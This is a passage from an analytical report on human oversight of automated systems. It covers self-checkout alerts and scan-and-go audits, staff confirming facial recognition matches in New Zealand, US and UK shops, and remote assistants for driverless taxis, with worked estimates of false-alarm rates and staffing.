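Hopkins also found that losses were 33% higher in stores with self-checkout than in stores without it. However, large city-centre stores may both lose more goods and be more likely to install the machines. The 22% is better evidence that self-checkout causes losses because it comes from a before-and-after comparison, which avoids that problem, though it can mislead if shoplifting rises everywhere in the same year. Kiosk Marketplace's *Self-checkout's shrink problem persists, report says* (2026) notes that the effect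 varied widely between retailers, store formats and groups of customers.

It is also uncertain whether the problem is growing. Convenience Store reports that total losses are no higher than in 2018, while The Grocer reports that self-checkout losses have increased as a share of all store sales. Both can be true if more shoppers use the machines and shops lose less elsewhere. Everseen's 2024 estimate puts losses at 0.46% of self-checkout sales, close to the 0.44% in the 2018 study.

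### How well the remedies worked

Shoppers corrected themselves in more than 80% of cases after an on-screen prompt to check or rescan an item. Missed-scan detection reduced losses by 9%, and personal displays reduced them by 12%. One retailer had 28% fewer walkaways after it installed exit gates.

The 9% can be much smaller than the 80% because missed scans are only one source of loss. In the 2018 data, they made up 9.5% of all recorded store losses. If a camera detected 90% of them and 80% of the shoppers it prompted then scanned the item, store losses would fall by about 7%. That is close to the reported 9%, assuming the 9% refers to all store losses and shoppers correct expensive items as readily as cheap ones.

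A display that detects nothing appears to have done slightly better than software that detects missed scans. This could mean that shoppers mostly need a reminder that someone may be watching. But the difference is small, and shops with a lot of casual theft could gain more from either measure than shops where most losses come from mistakes. In 2018 there was no evidence that displays worked, so the 12% is progress, but it doesn't justify replacing cameras with displays.

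The result for exit gates is harder to explain. The Grocer reports that the same retailer's store losses also fell by 0.3% to 0.4% of sales over 12 months. Even if walkaways had cost it 0.7% of self-checkout sales, the top of the usual range, a 28% reduction would save only about 0.2% of those sales, and a smaller share of the whole store's sales. The retailer may have had unusually many walkaways, or the gates may also have stopped people who pushed a full trolley straight past the checkouts. The retailer may also have made other changes that year.

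ECR Retail Loss commissioned the report, and its members include retailers that have spent heavily on self-checkout and would like to hear that the losses are manageable. This is a reason for caution about the remedies, but it makes the finding that self-checkout increases losses more believable, because those retailers would be unlikely to welcome it. The 2018 report also found higher losses, although the self-checkout maker NCR paid for part of the work. According to Kiosk Marketplace, Hopkins' report itself calls for more rigorous measurement.

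### Why many alerts are false

Suppose a camera system detects 90% of missed scans and wrongly flags 5% of the sales without one. These rates are assumptions, but the range of base rates, 1% to 4.8%, comes from the 2026 report. Alert precision is then:

precision = (base rate × 90%) ÷ [(base rate × 90%) + ((1 − base rate) × 5%)]

| Sales with a missed scan | Real alerts per 1,000 sales | False alerts per 1,000 sales | Alert precision |
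|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 3% | 27 | 49 | 36% |
| 4.8% | 43 | 48 | 48% |

Even at the highest base rate, slightly more than half of the alerts are false. At a base rate of 3%, a camera that detected every missed scan would raise precision only from 36% to 38%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it from 36% to 74%.

Shops can cut false alarms by combining two systems. The 2018 report describes shops using cameras to review weight alerts before anyone calls the attendant. If both systems have the assumed error rates and make their mistakes independently, precision at a base rate of 3% rises from 36% to 91%. However, the pair fails to catch about six of the 30 missed scans in every 1,000 sales, compared with three for one system alone. In practice the mistakes may not be independent, since a large reusable bag could upset the scale and block the camera's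 view at the same time.

The assumed precision seems to conflict with the finding that shoppers correct themselves in more than 80% of cases, since a shopper who has scanned everything has nothing to correct. If the "cases" are all prompts, at least 80% of prompts must follow a real missed scan. With a 90% hit rate, the false-alarm rate could then be no more than about 1.1% at the highest base rate and 0.2% at the lowest. If the cases are only real missed scans, the finding doesn't limit the false-alarm rate. Everseen similarly claims that its prompts clear over 80% of "non-scan events" without staff, a count that would exclude false alarms.

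### How false alarms affect the response

Store teams start to ignore weight alerts because so many are false, according to Retail TouchPoints' *How Computer Vision is Reducing Shrink and Reshaping Store Operations*. In ECR Retail Loss' study of mobile scanning, an interviewee described a test in which a man who had paid for only half of his goods set off the alarms, walked back in and set them off again. Staff ignored him both times. This is a second-hand story about one man, and it doesn't show that staff ignored him because of false alarms.

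Attendants can also clear an alert without looking at the goods. A retailer in the 2018 study did not want attendants "hiding behind a podium" and cancelling alerts remotely, so it measured how often they did this and looked for stores above the average. A high count could mean that attendants are careless, or that the machines raise too many false alerts.

The road-hazard experiment offers some indirect support. Rarity made participants miss more hazards only if they got feedback, and an attendant who walks over to a false alarm gets feedback too. But the participants were searching for hazards, while an attendant deciding whether to answer an alert has a warning to go on. A retailer could test the effect directly by varying the false-alarm rate between similar stores and timing attendants' responses.

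Ignoring some alerts can also be sensible. Suppose an attendant earning €18 an hour takes 30 seconds to answer an alert. The visit costs 15 cents and, if the alert is real, recovers an item worth €2.50, so answering is worthwhile if more than 6% of alerts are real. The 15% precision in the table is therefore enough when the shop is quiet. If other shoppers are waiting and the delay effectively costs €1, at least 40% of alerts must be real, which happens only at the highest base rate in the table.

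The attendant doesn't know what share of alerts are correct, and acting on one also risks a shouting match with the customer. An attendant who has learned that most alerts are false may keep ignoring them even after an update improves the system.

### Checking part of a basket

Some supermarkets offer "scan and go", which lets shoppers scan goods with a handheld scanner or a phone as they pick them up. There is no bagging area to weigh the goods, so the main safeguard is an audit. The system selects some shoppers before they pay, and an employee rescans some or all of their goods.

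Checking a few items is quick but usually misses a single mistake. Suppose a shopper has scanned 30 items and forgotten one, so the basket holds 31. An employee who checks five at random has a 5 in 31 chance, or 16%, of finding the forgotten item. To have an even chance, the employee would have to check 16 items.

If the shopper has forgotten two items, the basket holds 32. The employee finds neither only if both are among the 27 items left unchecked:

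27/32 × 26/31 = 71%

The employee finds at least one of the unscanned items 29% of the time. With five unscanned items in a basket of 35, the figure rises to 56%. Partial audits therefore catch someone who skips many items much more often than someone who forgets a single item, which may be acceptable to the shop.

In the 2018 study, five companies carried out 17 million partial audits in a year and found an error in 2.88% of them. In another set of nearly 20,000 audits, staff at one grocer rescanned every item for randomly chosen shoppers and found an error in 43.4%. ECR Retail Loss concluded that partial audits are highly unreliable.

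Checking only some of the items explains much of this difference, but not all of it. If 43.4% of baskets contained one unscanned item and staff checked five of 31 items, they would find an error in about 7% of baskets. Full audits also count items that a shopper scanned twice, which partial audits rarely reveal. Double scans made up 23% of item errors, and leaving them out lowers the 7% to roughly 5%, still well above 2.88%. Some staff may have checked whatever was easiest to reach, and the grocer that ran full audits may have had larger baskets or less careful shoppers than the other companies.

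Large baskets usually contain an error even if shoppers scan nearly every item correctly. The full audits implied a 30% chance of at least one error in a basket of 20 items and 60% in a basket of 50. Both figures fit an error rate of about 1.8% per item. The same arithmetic applies to AI-written reports, so a long one may well contain an error even if each statement is very likely to be right.

### Twelve million shopping trips

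The earlier study of mobile scanning, which ran from December 2013 to February 2015, used audit data from one large grocer. The grocer's customers made nearly 12 million scan-and-go trips in a year, and staff audited about 1 million of them. Staff checked an average of six items from a typical basket of 30, so they had a 20% chance of finding a single unscanned item. Unscanned goods made up 3.97% of the value of the items they checked. The grocer's overall loss rate was 1.47% of sales, according to Loss Prevention Media.

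Six items are too few to clear an individual shopper, but a million such checks can give a good estimate of overall loss if staff choose both shoppers and items at random. This grocer's staff probably did not choose at random. Items at the top of a basket are easier to reach, and a thief can bury unscanned goods at the bottom, which would make the estimate too low. Retailers in the study also used a shopper's record and behaviour to decide whom to audit. If this grocer did the same, its staff checked riskier shoppers than average, which would make the estimate too high.

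The grocer also told staff to stop after checking the chosen items, even if one was unscanned. Staff added that item to the bill or put it back on the shelf, and left about 24 items unchecked. The rule is odd because a basket with one unscanned item is more likely than most to contain another. Other retailers in the study rescanned the whole basket after finding an error.

A retailer would learn more about its losses from a small number of full random audits than from millions of partial ones. With 20,000 full audits, the margin of error on the 43.4% is only about 0.7 percentage points. One retailer in the 2018 study fully audited one in every 5,000 scan-and-go customers for this purpose. Ten retailers compared their methods in 2023, and Peacock discussed them with Beck in *Embracing the Evolution of Scan and Go*. Some retailers avoided random full audits because they inconvenience customers,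 while others offered vouchers to the people they stopped. Beck pointed out that knowing the error rate also helps retailers judge their checkers, since an employee who finds far fewer errors than expected may need training or be following a poor process.

Retailers would also like to know which items to check in a partial audit. A British grocer listed 486,000 items that its auditors had found unscanned in a year, worth just over €1.2 million, or about €2.50 each. Reusable carrier bags were the most common, followed by loose bananas and milk. But the 20 most common products made up only 6% of the total, so an employee who checked only those would miss nearly all the unscanned items. Some retailers instead give the employee a list of the scanned goods, from most to least expensive. If an expensive bottle is in the trolley but not near the top of the list, the employee can tell that it wasn't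 scanned without rescanning anything.

Audits may also discourage people from skipping items. The deterrent is modest, since shoppers who get caught usually just pay for the goods and can always say they thought the item had scanned. It also depends on staff doing the check properly. On one store visit, the researchers found staff more concerned with getting customers through a faulty payment process than with rescanning their shopping.

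### What still falls to the attendant

Prompts are most useful for honest mistakes, because the shopper is standing next to the item and is usually willing to scan it. They also reduce attendants' workload. Everseen says its system reduces staff interventions by 30%, but the company sells cameras and has an incentive to publish its best figure.

Prompts can also lower the precision of the remaining alerts. At a base rate of 3%, the system in the earlier example correctly flags 27 missed scans and raises 49 false alerts in every 1,000 sales. If prompted shoppers correct 80% of the flagged missed scans, about five are left. If each false alert still needs the attendant, the attendant answers 54 alerts to find those five, so precision falls from 36% to 10%. At a base rate of 1%, it falls to between 3% and 4%, below the 6% needed to make answering an alert worth the attendant's time even in a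 quiet shop.

The shop could let shoppers dismiss a prompt themselves, which would spare the attendant the false alerts, but a thief could dismiss it too. As a compromise, the shop could call the attendant only after several dismissed prompts in one sale, though some unpaid items would get through.

The people who don't correct themselves probably include most of those who skipped an item on purpose. Attendants would then have fewer conversations about missed scans, but a larger share of them would be unpleasant. An alert gives an attendant better information, and perhaps a picture of the item to point to, but it doesn't give them more power over someone who refuses to pay or make them more willing to argue.

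When a shopper walks away without paying, the attendant has only a few seconds to act, and most existing missed-scan technology is not built to catch this, according to *Convenience Store*. Some retailers also expect shoppers to adapt by switching barcodes, stacking products to hide one from the camera or finding ways to make a payment fail. Attendants who have time to watch shoppers may notice a new trick before anyone has designed an alert for it.

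Everseen, citing the 2026 report, says that every 10,000 additional self-checkout sales lead to about 1,000 more calls for help, and that staff take an average of 2.27 seconds longer to react. It also says that better training for attendants helped them respond to alerts 30% faster and cut store losses by 0.23% of sales. If that is right, a shop with good cameras can still gain a lot from a good attendant.

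Someone also has to check sales that raise no alert, or the shop will not find out when the camera overlooks a missed scan. In the example with a 3% base rate, about 925 of every 1,000 sales raise no alert, and three of those contain a missed scan. An attendant would have to check about 300 of them to find one. That is far too much work to recover €2.50, but a few hundred random checks a week across a chain of stores would show whether the camera still catches nine in ten missed scans.

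## Store staff who confirm facial recognition matches

Some supermarkets also use facial recognition software. Cameras photograph everyone who comes in, and the software compares each face with a watchlist of people whom staff have recorded for violence, theft or similar behaviour. When it reports a match, employees decide whether the match is right and whether to act on it. This is human oversight of AI in the full sense, because staff are reviewing a judgement made by the software.

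### The Foodstuffs trial

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, tested facial recognition in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024, while the country's Privacy Commissioner ran an inquiry into the trial. The software scored how closely each face resembled those on the store's watchlist, and at first alerted staff when a score reached 90%. Two trained employees then had to confirm the match before anyone approached the shopper.

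The first three figures below come from *FRT Inquiry* (2025), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's summary of its findings. The rest come from an evaluation by the analytics firm Scarlatti, as reported in Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024).

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned, including repeat visits | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
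| Confirmed matches | 1,208 |
| People approached | About 870 |
| Wrong people approached | 9 |
| Wrong people asked to leave | 2 |

Staff did not confirm 534 of the alerts, or 31%. Because so few shoppers are on a watchlist, wrongly flagging only one scan in 420,000 would be enough to produce that share. The score is also a poor guide to how often alerts are right. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner describes it as the likelihood that two images match, but if that were true, at least nine in ten alerts should have been correct.

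The human check seems to have stopped most false matches. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false and the nine wrong approaches were the only false matches that staff accepted, then staff accepted fewer than 2% of the false matches they saw. The true share is probably higher, because some of the 534 may have been real matches that nobody confirmed, and the nine would not include shoppers whom staff wrongly confirmed but never approached.

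Foodstuffs said it had been right over 98% of the time across its 1,742 alerts. Consumer NZ had already objected to an earlier version of this calculation in *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*, because staff can only accuse the wrong person if they approach someone. There were nine errors in about 870 approaches, or roughly one in 97.

The true number may be higher. Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* quotes the full inquiry report as finding up to 13 cases in which staff approached someone without two people checking the match, or discovered afterwards that they had the wrong person. In another 104 cases, store notes were unclear about the match, the approach or both. Sagen adds these together to get 117 potential failures, which is fair as an upper limit, but an incomplete note doesn't mean staff stopped an innocent shopper.

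Scarlatti estimated that the technology reduced serious harm by 16%, and the Commissioner found that the trial complied with privacy law. The check reduced the number of errors, but according to Sagen, the evaluators thought facial recognition had most likely still increased people's chances of being wrongly approached, because staff approached more people.

### How errors got past the check

Te Ani Solomon was shopping at a New World supermarket in Rotorua on 2 April 2024 when staff mistook her for someone they had banned. She showed identification and tried to reason with them, according to *Rotorua mother wrongly identified by supermarket as a thief* (1News, 2024). She says in *Facial recognition fails tech and ethics tests* (Waatea News, 2024) that staff were looking at a phone picture of another Māori woman, who was wearing a cap.

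The store told the NZ Herald that two trained employees must verify every match, but that "our team didn’t err on the side of caution". It is unclear whether two people looked and both got it wrong, or whether the second check never really happened. The figure of up to 13 failures doesn't separate these possibilities either. They need different remedies, since better training in comparing faces won't help if the second person doesn't check.

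Sagen reports that the inquiry named low-quality images as one of four factors in a serious misidentification, and that it said Foodstuffs should have checked for them before the trial began. Identification cards may not settle whether a match is correct. A watchlist entry includes a name only if the store managed to get one, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026).

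During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the threshold from 90% to 92.5%, gave staff more training and changed how they verified matches. The Commissioner's office hoped the higher threshold would also reduce the "computer says yes" risk, which is much the same as automation bias. The threshold is now 93%. Two employees must check each new watchlist entry, including the photograph's quality, and stores review their lists every quarter for entries that cause too many false matches.

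With a higher threshold, the software will overlook more people who are on the list. The privacy rules also make the human check harder to audit. The system deletes the shopper's image at midnight, and the record it emails to head office has no picture. An auditor can therefore see that two people confirmed a match, but may not be able to judge whether the faces looked alike unless the store has kept separate CCTV footage.

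News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026) reports that New Zealand's other big supermarket group is now also testing the technology in two stores.

### Rite Aid's false matches

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020, with far weaker safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, described the results in a December 2023 complaint. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, so they were never tested at trial.

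According to the complaint, Rite Aid built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people, often from blurry security footage or pictures taken on employees' phones. It did not test the software's accuracy before using it, and did not track how often matches were false. Over five days, one watchlist entry produced more than 900 alerts at over 130 stores, in cities as far apart as New York and Los Angeles. No shopper could have made all those visits, so anyone who looked at the alerts together would have seen that some of them were false.

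An employee in one store saw only that store's alerts, though. The Commission said Rite Aid had not trained staff adequately or made clear that the software could be wrong. A later version let employees report bad matches, and company policy required them to, but Rite Aid did not make sure they did. Employees acting on false matches followed shoppers, searched them, ordered them to leave and called the police. In one case they searched an 11-year-old girl. In another, staff called the police on a Black woman although they described the person on the watchlist as white and blonde.

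That last error is hard to blame on a poor photograph, because employees could see that the two people looked nothing alike and still acted on the alert. This is an extreme case of automation bias. The 2023 order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected. The chain closed its last stores in 2025.

### When the match is right and the accusation is wrong

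Several recent British errors happened even though the software apparently identified the right person. Sainsbury's had the Facewatch system running in 55 supermarkets by July 2026 and planned to add it to up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026).

On 7 November 2026, security guards escorted Monia Indge, a 58-year-old with terminal cancer, out of a Sainsbury's in Bromley. A member of staff had mistaken her for someone the system had flagged. Two weeks earlier, two employees had wrongly told another shopper, Oleh Sinkevych, to leave a branch in Canada Water. Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reports that Facewatch told the press its software had flagged the right people both times and the human check had failed.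 The company has an interest in saying so, but it also accepted a share of the responsibility. Sinkevych thought the software was leading staff to "switch off their own judgement".

Donaldson's *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store* (2026) reports that three members of staff at Elephant and Castle removed Warren Rajah in February because they mistakenly believed the facial recognition system had flagged him. Accounts of an August case in East Dulwich conflict. Slovenian outlet Monitor's *Samodejno prepoznavanje obrazov kupca v veleblagovnici po krivem obtožilo tatvine* (2026) says that the system misidentified a comedian and staff followed it blindly. Russian outlet Sostav.ru's *Британский магазин приостановил ИИ-распознавание лиц после обвинения покупателя в краже* (2026) reports what seems to be the same case, but says the shop blamed an employee for mishandling a correct alert.

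If the companies are right, these employees failed at a different task from the one in the Foodstuffs rules. Confirming an alert means comparing two pictures, but someone then has to find that person among the shoppers, perhaps several minutes later and from memory. Even if two people confirm the match correctly, a guard can still approach the wrong person. Foodstuffs allows contracted guards to respond once two employees have confirmed a match, so the guard who approaches the shopper may not have compared the pictures. As a simple precaution, the guard could carry both images and check them again before speaking to anyone.

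Errors can also occur before the software runs. A man in Cardiff was wrongly accused of stealing £75 worth of goods from a B&M store, and Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* attributes this to human error rather than a false match. If staff put an innocent person on a watchlist, the software can recognise him correctly every time he visits, and everyone who compares the pictures will confirm the match.

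### The AI Act's two-person rule

For some systems, Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will bar organisations from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people by comparing them with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. A supermarket watchlist fits this description. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. It also exempts uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A shop could not use that exemption, so the rule may be stricter for a supermarket than for the police.

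The rule is due to apply from 2 December 2027, and only in the EU, so it would not have protected Solomon or Indge. A retailer that follows it would still have to comply with data protection law to use facial recognition lawfully.

The Act does not explain in detail what it means for two people to verify a match "separately". Under an introductory recital, one of them may be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log each verification automatically. The article does not explicitly require the second person to decide without knowing the first person's answer. Two logged confirmations could therefore come from two careful comparisons, or from one comparison that the second person trusted without making their own.

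### How much a second check helps

Suppose each employee wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. The share that both confirm is:

first person's error rate × share of those errors that the second person repeats

| Second person | Share of the first person's errors repeated | False matches that both confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Decides independently | 10% | 1% |
| Is partly swayed by the first | 50% | 5% |
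| Copies the first | 100% | 10% |

If the two people's errors are independent, the second check removes nine tenths of the mistakes that one person would make. It removes none if the second person always agrees with the first, though the shop still pays for the check and may feel safer.

Keeping the two people apart does not make their errors independent. Some false matches are harder than others, because the two faces really are alike or the watchlist photograph is blurred. Say that one false match in ten is a close lookalike that each employee wrongly confirms 82% of the time, while each wrongly confirms only 2% of the rest. Each person's overall error rate is still 10%. But both confirm 6.8% of false matches, even if they have never spoken to each other:

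(10% × 82% × 82%) + (90% × 2% × 2%) = 6.8%

The software sends staff only the faces it rated as similar, so lookalikes are probably common among false matches. The Commissioner requires human checks partly because the software has not been trained on New Zealand's population and may make more mistakes with Māori and Pacific people. But people also tend to be worse at telling apart unfamiliar faces from other ethnic groups, so two employees from the same background might both make the same mistake as the software.

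As with paired alert systems at a checkout, requiring both people to agree also makes a shop miss more of the people it is looking for. A supermarket may reasonably accept this in exchange for fewer false accusations.

Foodstuffs requires two people to verify a match, but its assessment does not specify that they must do so without conferring. Shops could make the second check more useful by recording both employees' answers before they talk, and by giving the second employee different evidence, such as live footage instead of the same cropped still. They could also plant a few false matches to measure how often both employees wrongly confirm them.

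### What these employees had that attendants lack

Foodstuffs staff could stop a false match from going any further by declining to confirm it, since the default was to do nothing. A self-checkout attendant who suspects a missed scan, by contrast, has to confront someone to have any effect. Rite Aid's employees could also have ignored a bad match, but the company gave them little reason to think they should.

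Foodstuffs staff usually had good access to the relevant facts too, except where the watchlist photograph was poor. The alert showed them whom to look at, and they could compare pictures and check CCTV footage. Rite Aid's staff often worked from bad photographs, without adequate training or any record of how often the system was wrong. A self-checkout attendant may have no picture of an item at the bottom of a trolley.

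Staff who confirm matches differ most from attendants at a busy checkout in self-control. The average Foodstuffs store had 70 alerts in seven months, or about one every three days, while most attendants in Beck's 2022 survey dealt with age checks many times an hour. With so few alerts, staff who confirm matches have time to spend two minutes on each one. But they also get very little practice, and may feel rushed because the shopper is already walking around the store. The same check would be much harder to do well if each store had 70 alerts a day.

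Staff intentions are less reassuring, because staff who have been threatened at work have good reason to want repeat offenders out and may prefer removing an innocent shopper to letting a violent one stay. The shopper suffers most of the harm from that mistake. Sainsbury's offered Indge a £150 voucher ten days after its guards removed her from the shop.

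## Remote assistants for driverless cars

People who support driverless taxis share a fleet and help whichever car sends a request. This makes their work more like a self-checkout attendant's than that of staff who confirm facial recognition matches, who may wait days for an alert. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, calls its support workers remote assistance agents. They work from offices in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

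### 70 people for 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo replied in a letter of 17 February that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and more than 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent on duty, while most attendants in Beck's survey wanted no more than six machines each.

The number of moving cars per agent is lower, because some of the fleet is always parked or charging. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week. If they averaged 15 miles an hour, which is a guess, about 1,600 were on the road at once, or 23 per agent. Waymo treats the real ratio as confidential. These figures are also dated, since Waymo had expanded from six cities to 13 metropolitan areas by September, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*

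Agents may be able to manage even this many cars on average. Waymo provided about 400,000 trips a week, or 34 per hour for each agent on duty. If each trip led to one 30-second request, agents would be busy only 28% of the time. Outsiders can't check that assumption, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

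An agent might check whether a car is clean, answer a question about the road, or suggest a path around an obstacle. Agents cannot steer or brake, and the car's software decides whether to follow their advice. Waymo has one exception, a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February they had used it only in training.

Waymo says agents' advice reaches the car within "a matter of seconds" on average, and that most of the time the car resolves its question by itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) also compares the speed of the connection to the blink of an eye, with a median delay of 150 milliseconds for American offices and 250 for those abroad. But those delays cover only a signal's one-way trip, not the time the agent needs to look at the scene and decide.

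A team of senior agents in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The student had minor injuries. The car had braked without an agent's help, and Waymo does not design remote assistance to prevent collisions in real time.

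Tesla gives its remote staff more power. They also answer a queue of requests and can't connect to a car whenever they like, but as a last resort they may drive it themselves at up to 10 mph, if it is stationary or almost stationary when they take over.

### What has to happen before an agent can help

Agents who wait for requests depend on the car to do several things correctly first. Motional, another company that replied to Markey, gives the example of unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point. The car detects something unusual, stops safely, and sends the remote centre a description and a proposed plan. It waits for an agent to approve the plan or suggest another, then checks that the way is clear before moving. Waymo's cars sometimes keep driving while they wait, but they too have to detect the difficulty first.

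This arrangement spares agents the hardest part of a vigilance task, which is watching 23 video feeds for hours in case one car goes wrong. Each request is a handover, like an age check at a self-checkout, and the agent who takes it knows which car needs help.

The agent can still give the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. There was no crash.

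The companies had assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. That safeguard probably works better for some kinds of advice than others. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. But if the car requests help because it can't determine whether a bus has its signals on, it has little basis for overruling the agent. In Austin, the car had stopped correctly, and human advice made the outcome worse.

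### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but from about 5 p.m. agents fell behind with the requests, and some cars sat waiting at junctions.

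In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, although some had other causes, such as congestion. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after the surge began.

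Emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders. Waymo attributed the hotline delays to the same surge in requests, according to the county's transport authority, SFCTA. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

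A staffing ratio can work well on average and still fail in a blackout. Suppose 20 agents share 800 cars, or 40 cars each, and each request takes 30 seconds. Each car needs help once every two hours on an ordinary day, but after every ten minutes of driving in a blackout.

| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered per hour | 400 | 2,400 |
| Share of agents' time in use | 17% | 100% |
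| Average wait for an agent | Almost none | 9.5 minutes |
| Cars stopped at any moment | About 3 | About 400 |

The agents can answer at most 2,400 requests an hour, or one per car every 20 minutes. Each car drives for only ten of those minutes, so half the fleet is stopped at any moment.

A large team handles random clusters of requests better than a lone attendant does, because when one agent is busy another is usually free. The team has this advantage only when the cars need help for unrelated reasons. A blackout makes them all need help at once, just as a failed card network would stop every machine in a self-checkout area.

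According to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if agents deal with each car separately.

Keeping up with the blackout in the example would take about 40 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of cars or requests is cheaper. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests.

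### Cars that are wrong and do not ask

Waymo says that software improvements have reduced the number of requests for help its cars send per mile. Fewer requests mean less work for agents, but also fewer chances to catch a mistake. Overconfident software would also send fewer requests, so a falling rate doesn't show by itself that the cars are getting safer.

Texas officials had reported that Waymo cars illegally passed school buses at least 19 times that school year before the January incident in Austin, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. Some of the cars that passed buses may have done so without asking for help, but the NTSB's account doesn't cover whether they contacted an agent.

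On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. A human operator was in the driver's seat. The NTSB found that the system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, and it never correctly predicted where she was going.

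The software did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. As designed, it then held back emergency braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had included this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. An alert at the end of that second would have come 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for the operator and certainly for an agent in a remote office. Uber's system also turned off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while it was driving.

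### One person watching one car

The operator in Tempe supervised only one car. Her job was to watch the road continuously and take over in an emergency, without waiting for a request. Uber required operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake.

She was streaming a television show on her phone instead, and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that she had spent 34% of her time in the car glancing at the phone (SiliconANGLE, 2019). The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

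The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It called her long distraction a typical effect of that complacency.

In the flight simulation, people who had nothing to do except monitor the software caught its failures very efficiently, but those failures came every few minutes. The operator in Tempe, by contrast, was on her second lap of a fixed test route. She had little to do as long as the car drove well, and she watched something else.

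A camera in the car filmed the operator, so Uber could have noticed the inattention, but it rarely reviewed the recordings. It had also stopped putting a second operator in each test car. If two people each independently looked away 34% of the time, both would be looking away only 12% of the time. The real benefit could be smaller, because two people might chat or each rely on the other to watch. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

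The crash shows that an operator can stop paying attention even with only one machine to watch, though a single crash can't show how often this happens. Some companies take other steps to keep operators attentive. May Mobility, which also replied to Markey, gives its remote agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and keeps personal phones out of reach. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, also restricts phones and tells staff to leave their desks during breaks, although their shifts last 12 hours.

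### Which parts of an attendant's job are similar

An attendant's job combines both arrangements. Age checks and weight alerts resemble requests to a remote agent, while missed scans and walkaways that raise no alert are more like the danger in Tempe.

A shop could copy Waymo more closely by having attendants only respond to alerts, so that each could cover more machines. The shop may accept losing whatever its cameras overlook, because a missed scan costs little. An undetected error in a driverless car could kill someone, so a car company that gives up continuous human monitoring needs far stronger evidence that its software detects its own mistakes.

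Attendants have one advantage over remote agents because they work among the machines they supervise. An attendant on the way to an age check may notice someone pushing a full trolley past the tills, whereas a Waymo agent helping one car isn't watching the others.

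## People who approve AI decisions and AI-written code

Many overseers in offices, hospitals and software companies work like a remote agent who answers a question about one car and then moves on to the next. They look at one recommendation, diagnosis or piece of code, accept or reject it, and open another. Unlike a self-checkout attendant, whose customer may leave first, they can usually keep the case on the screen until they have decided. That should make errors easier to catch, but the evidence is mixed.

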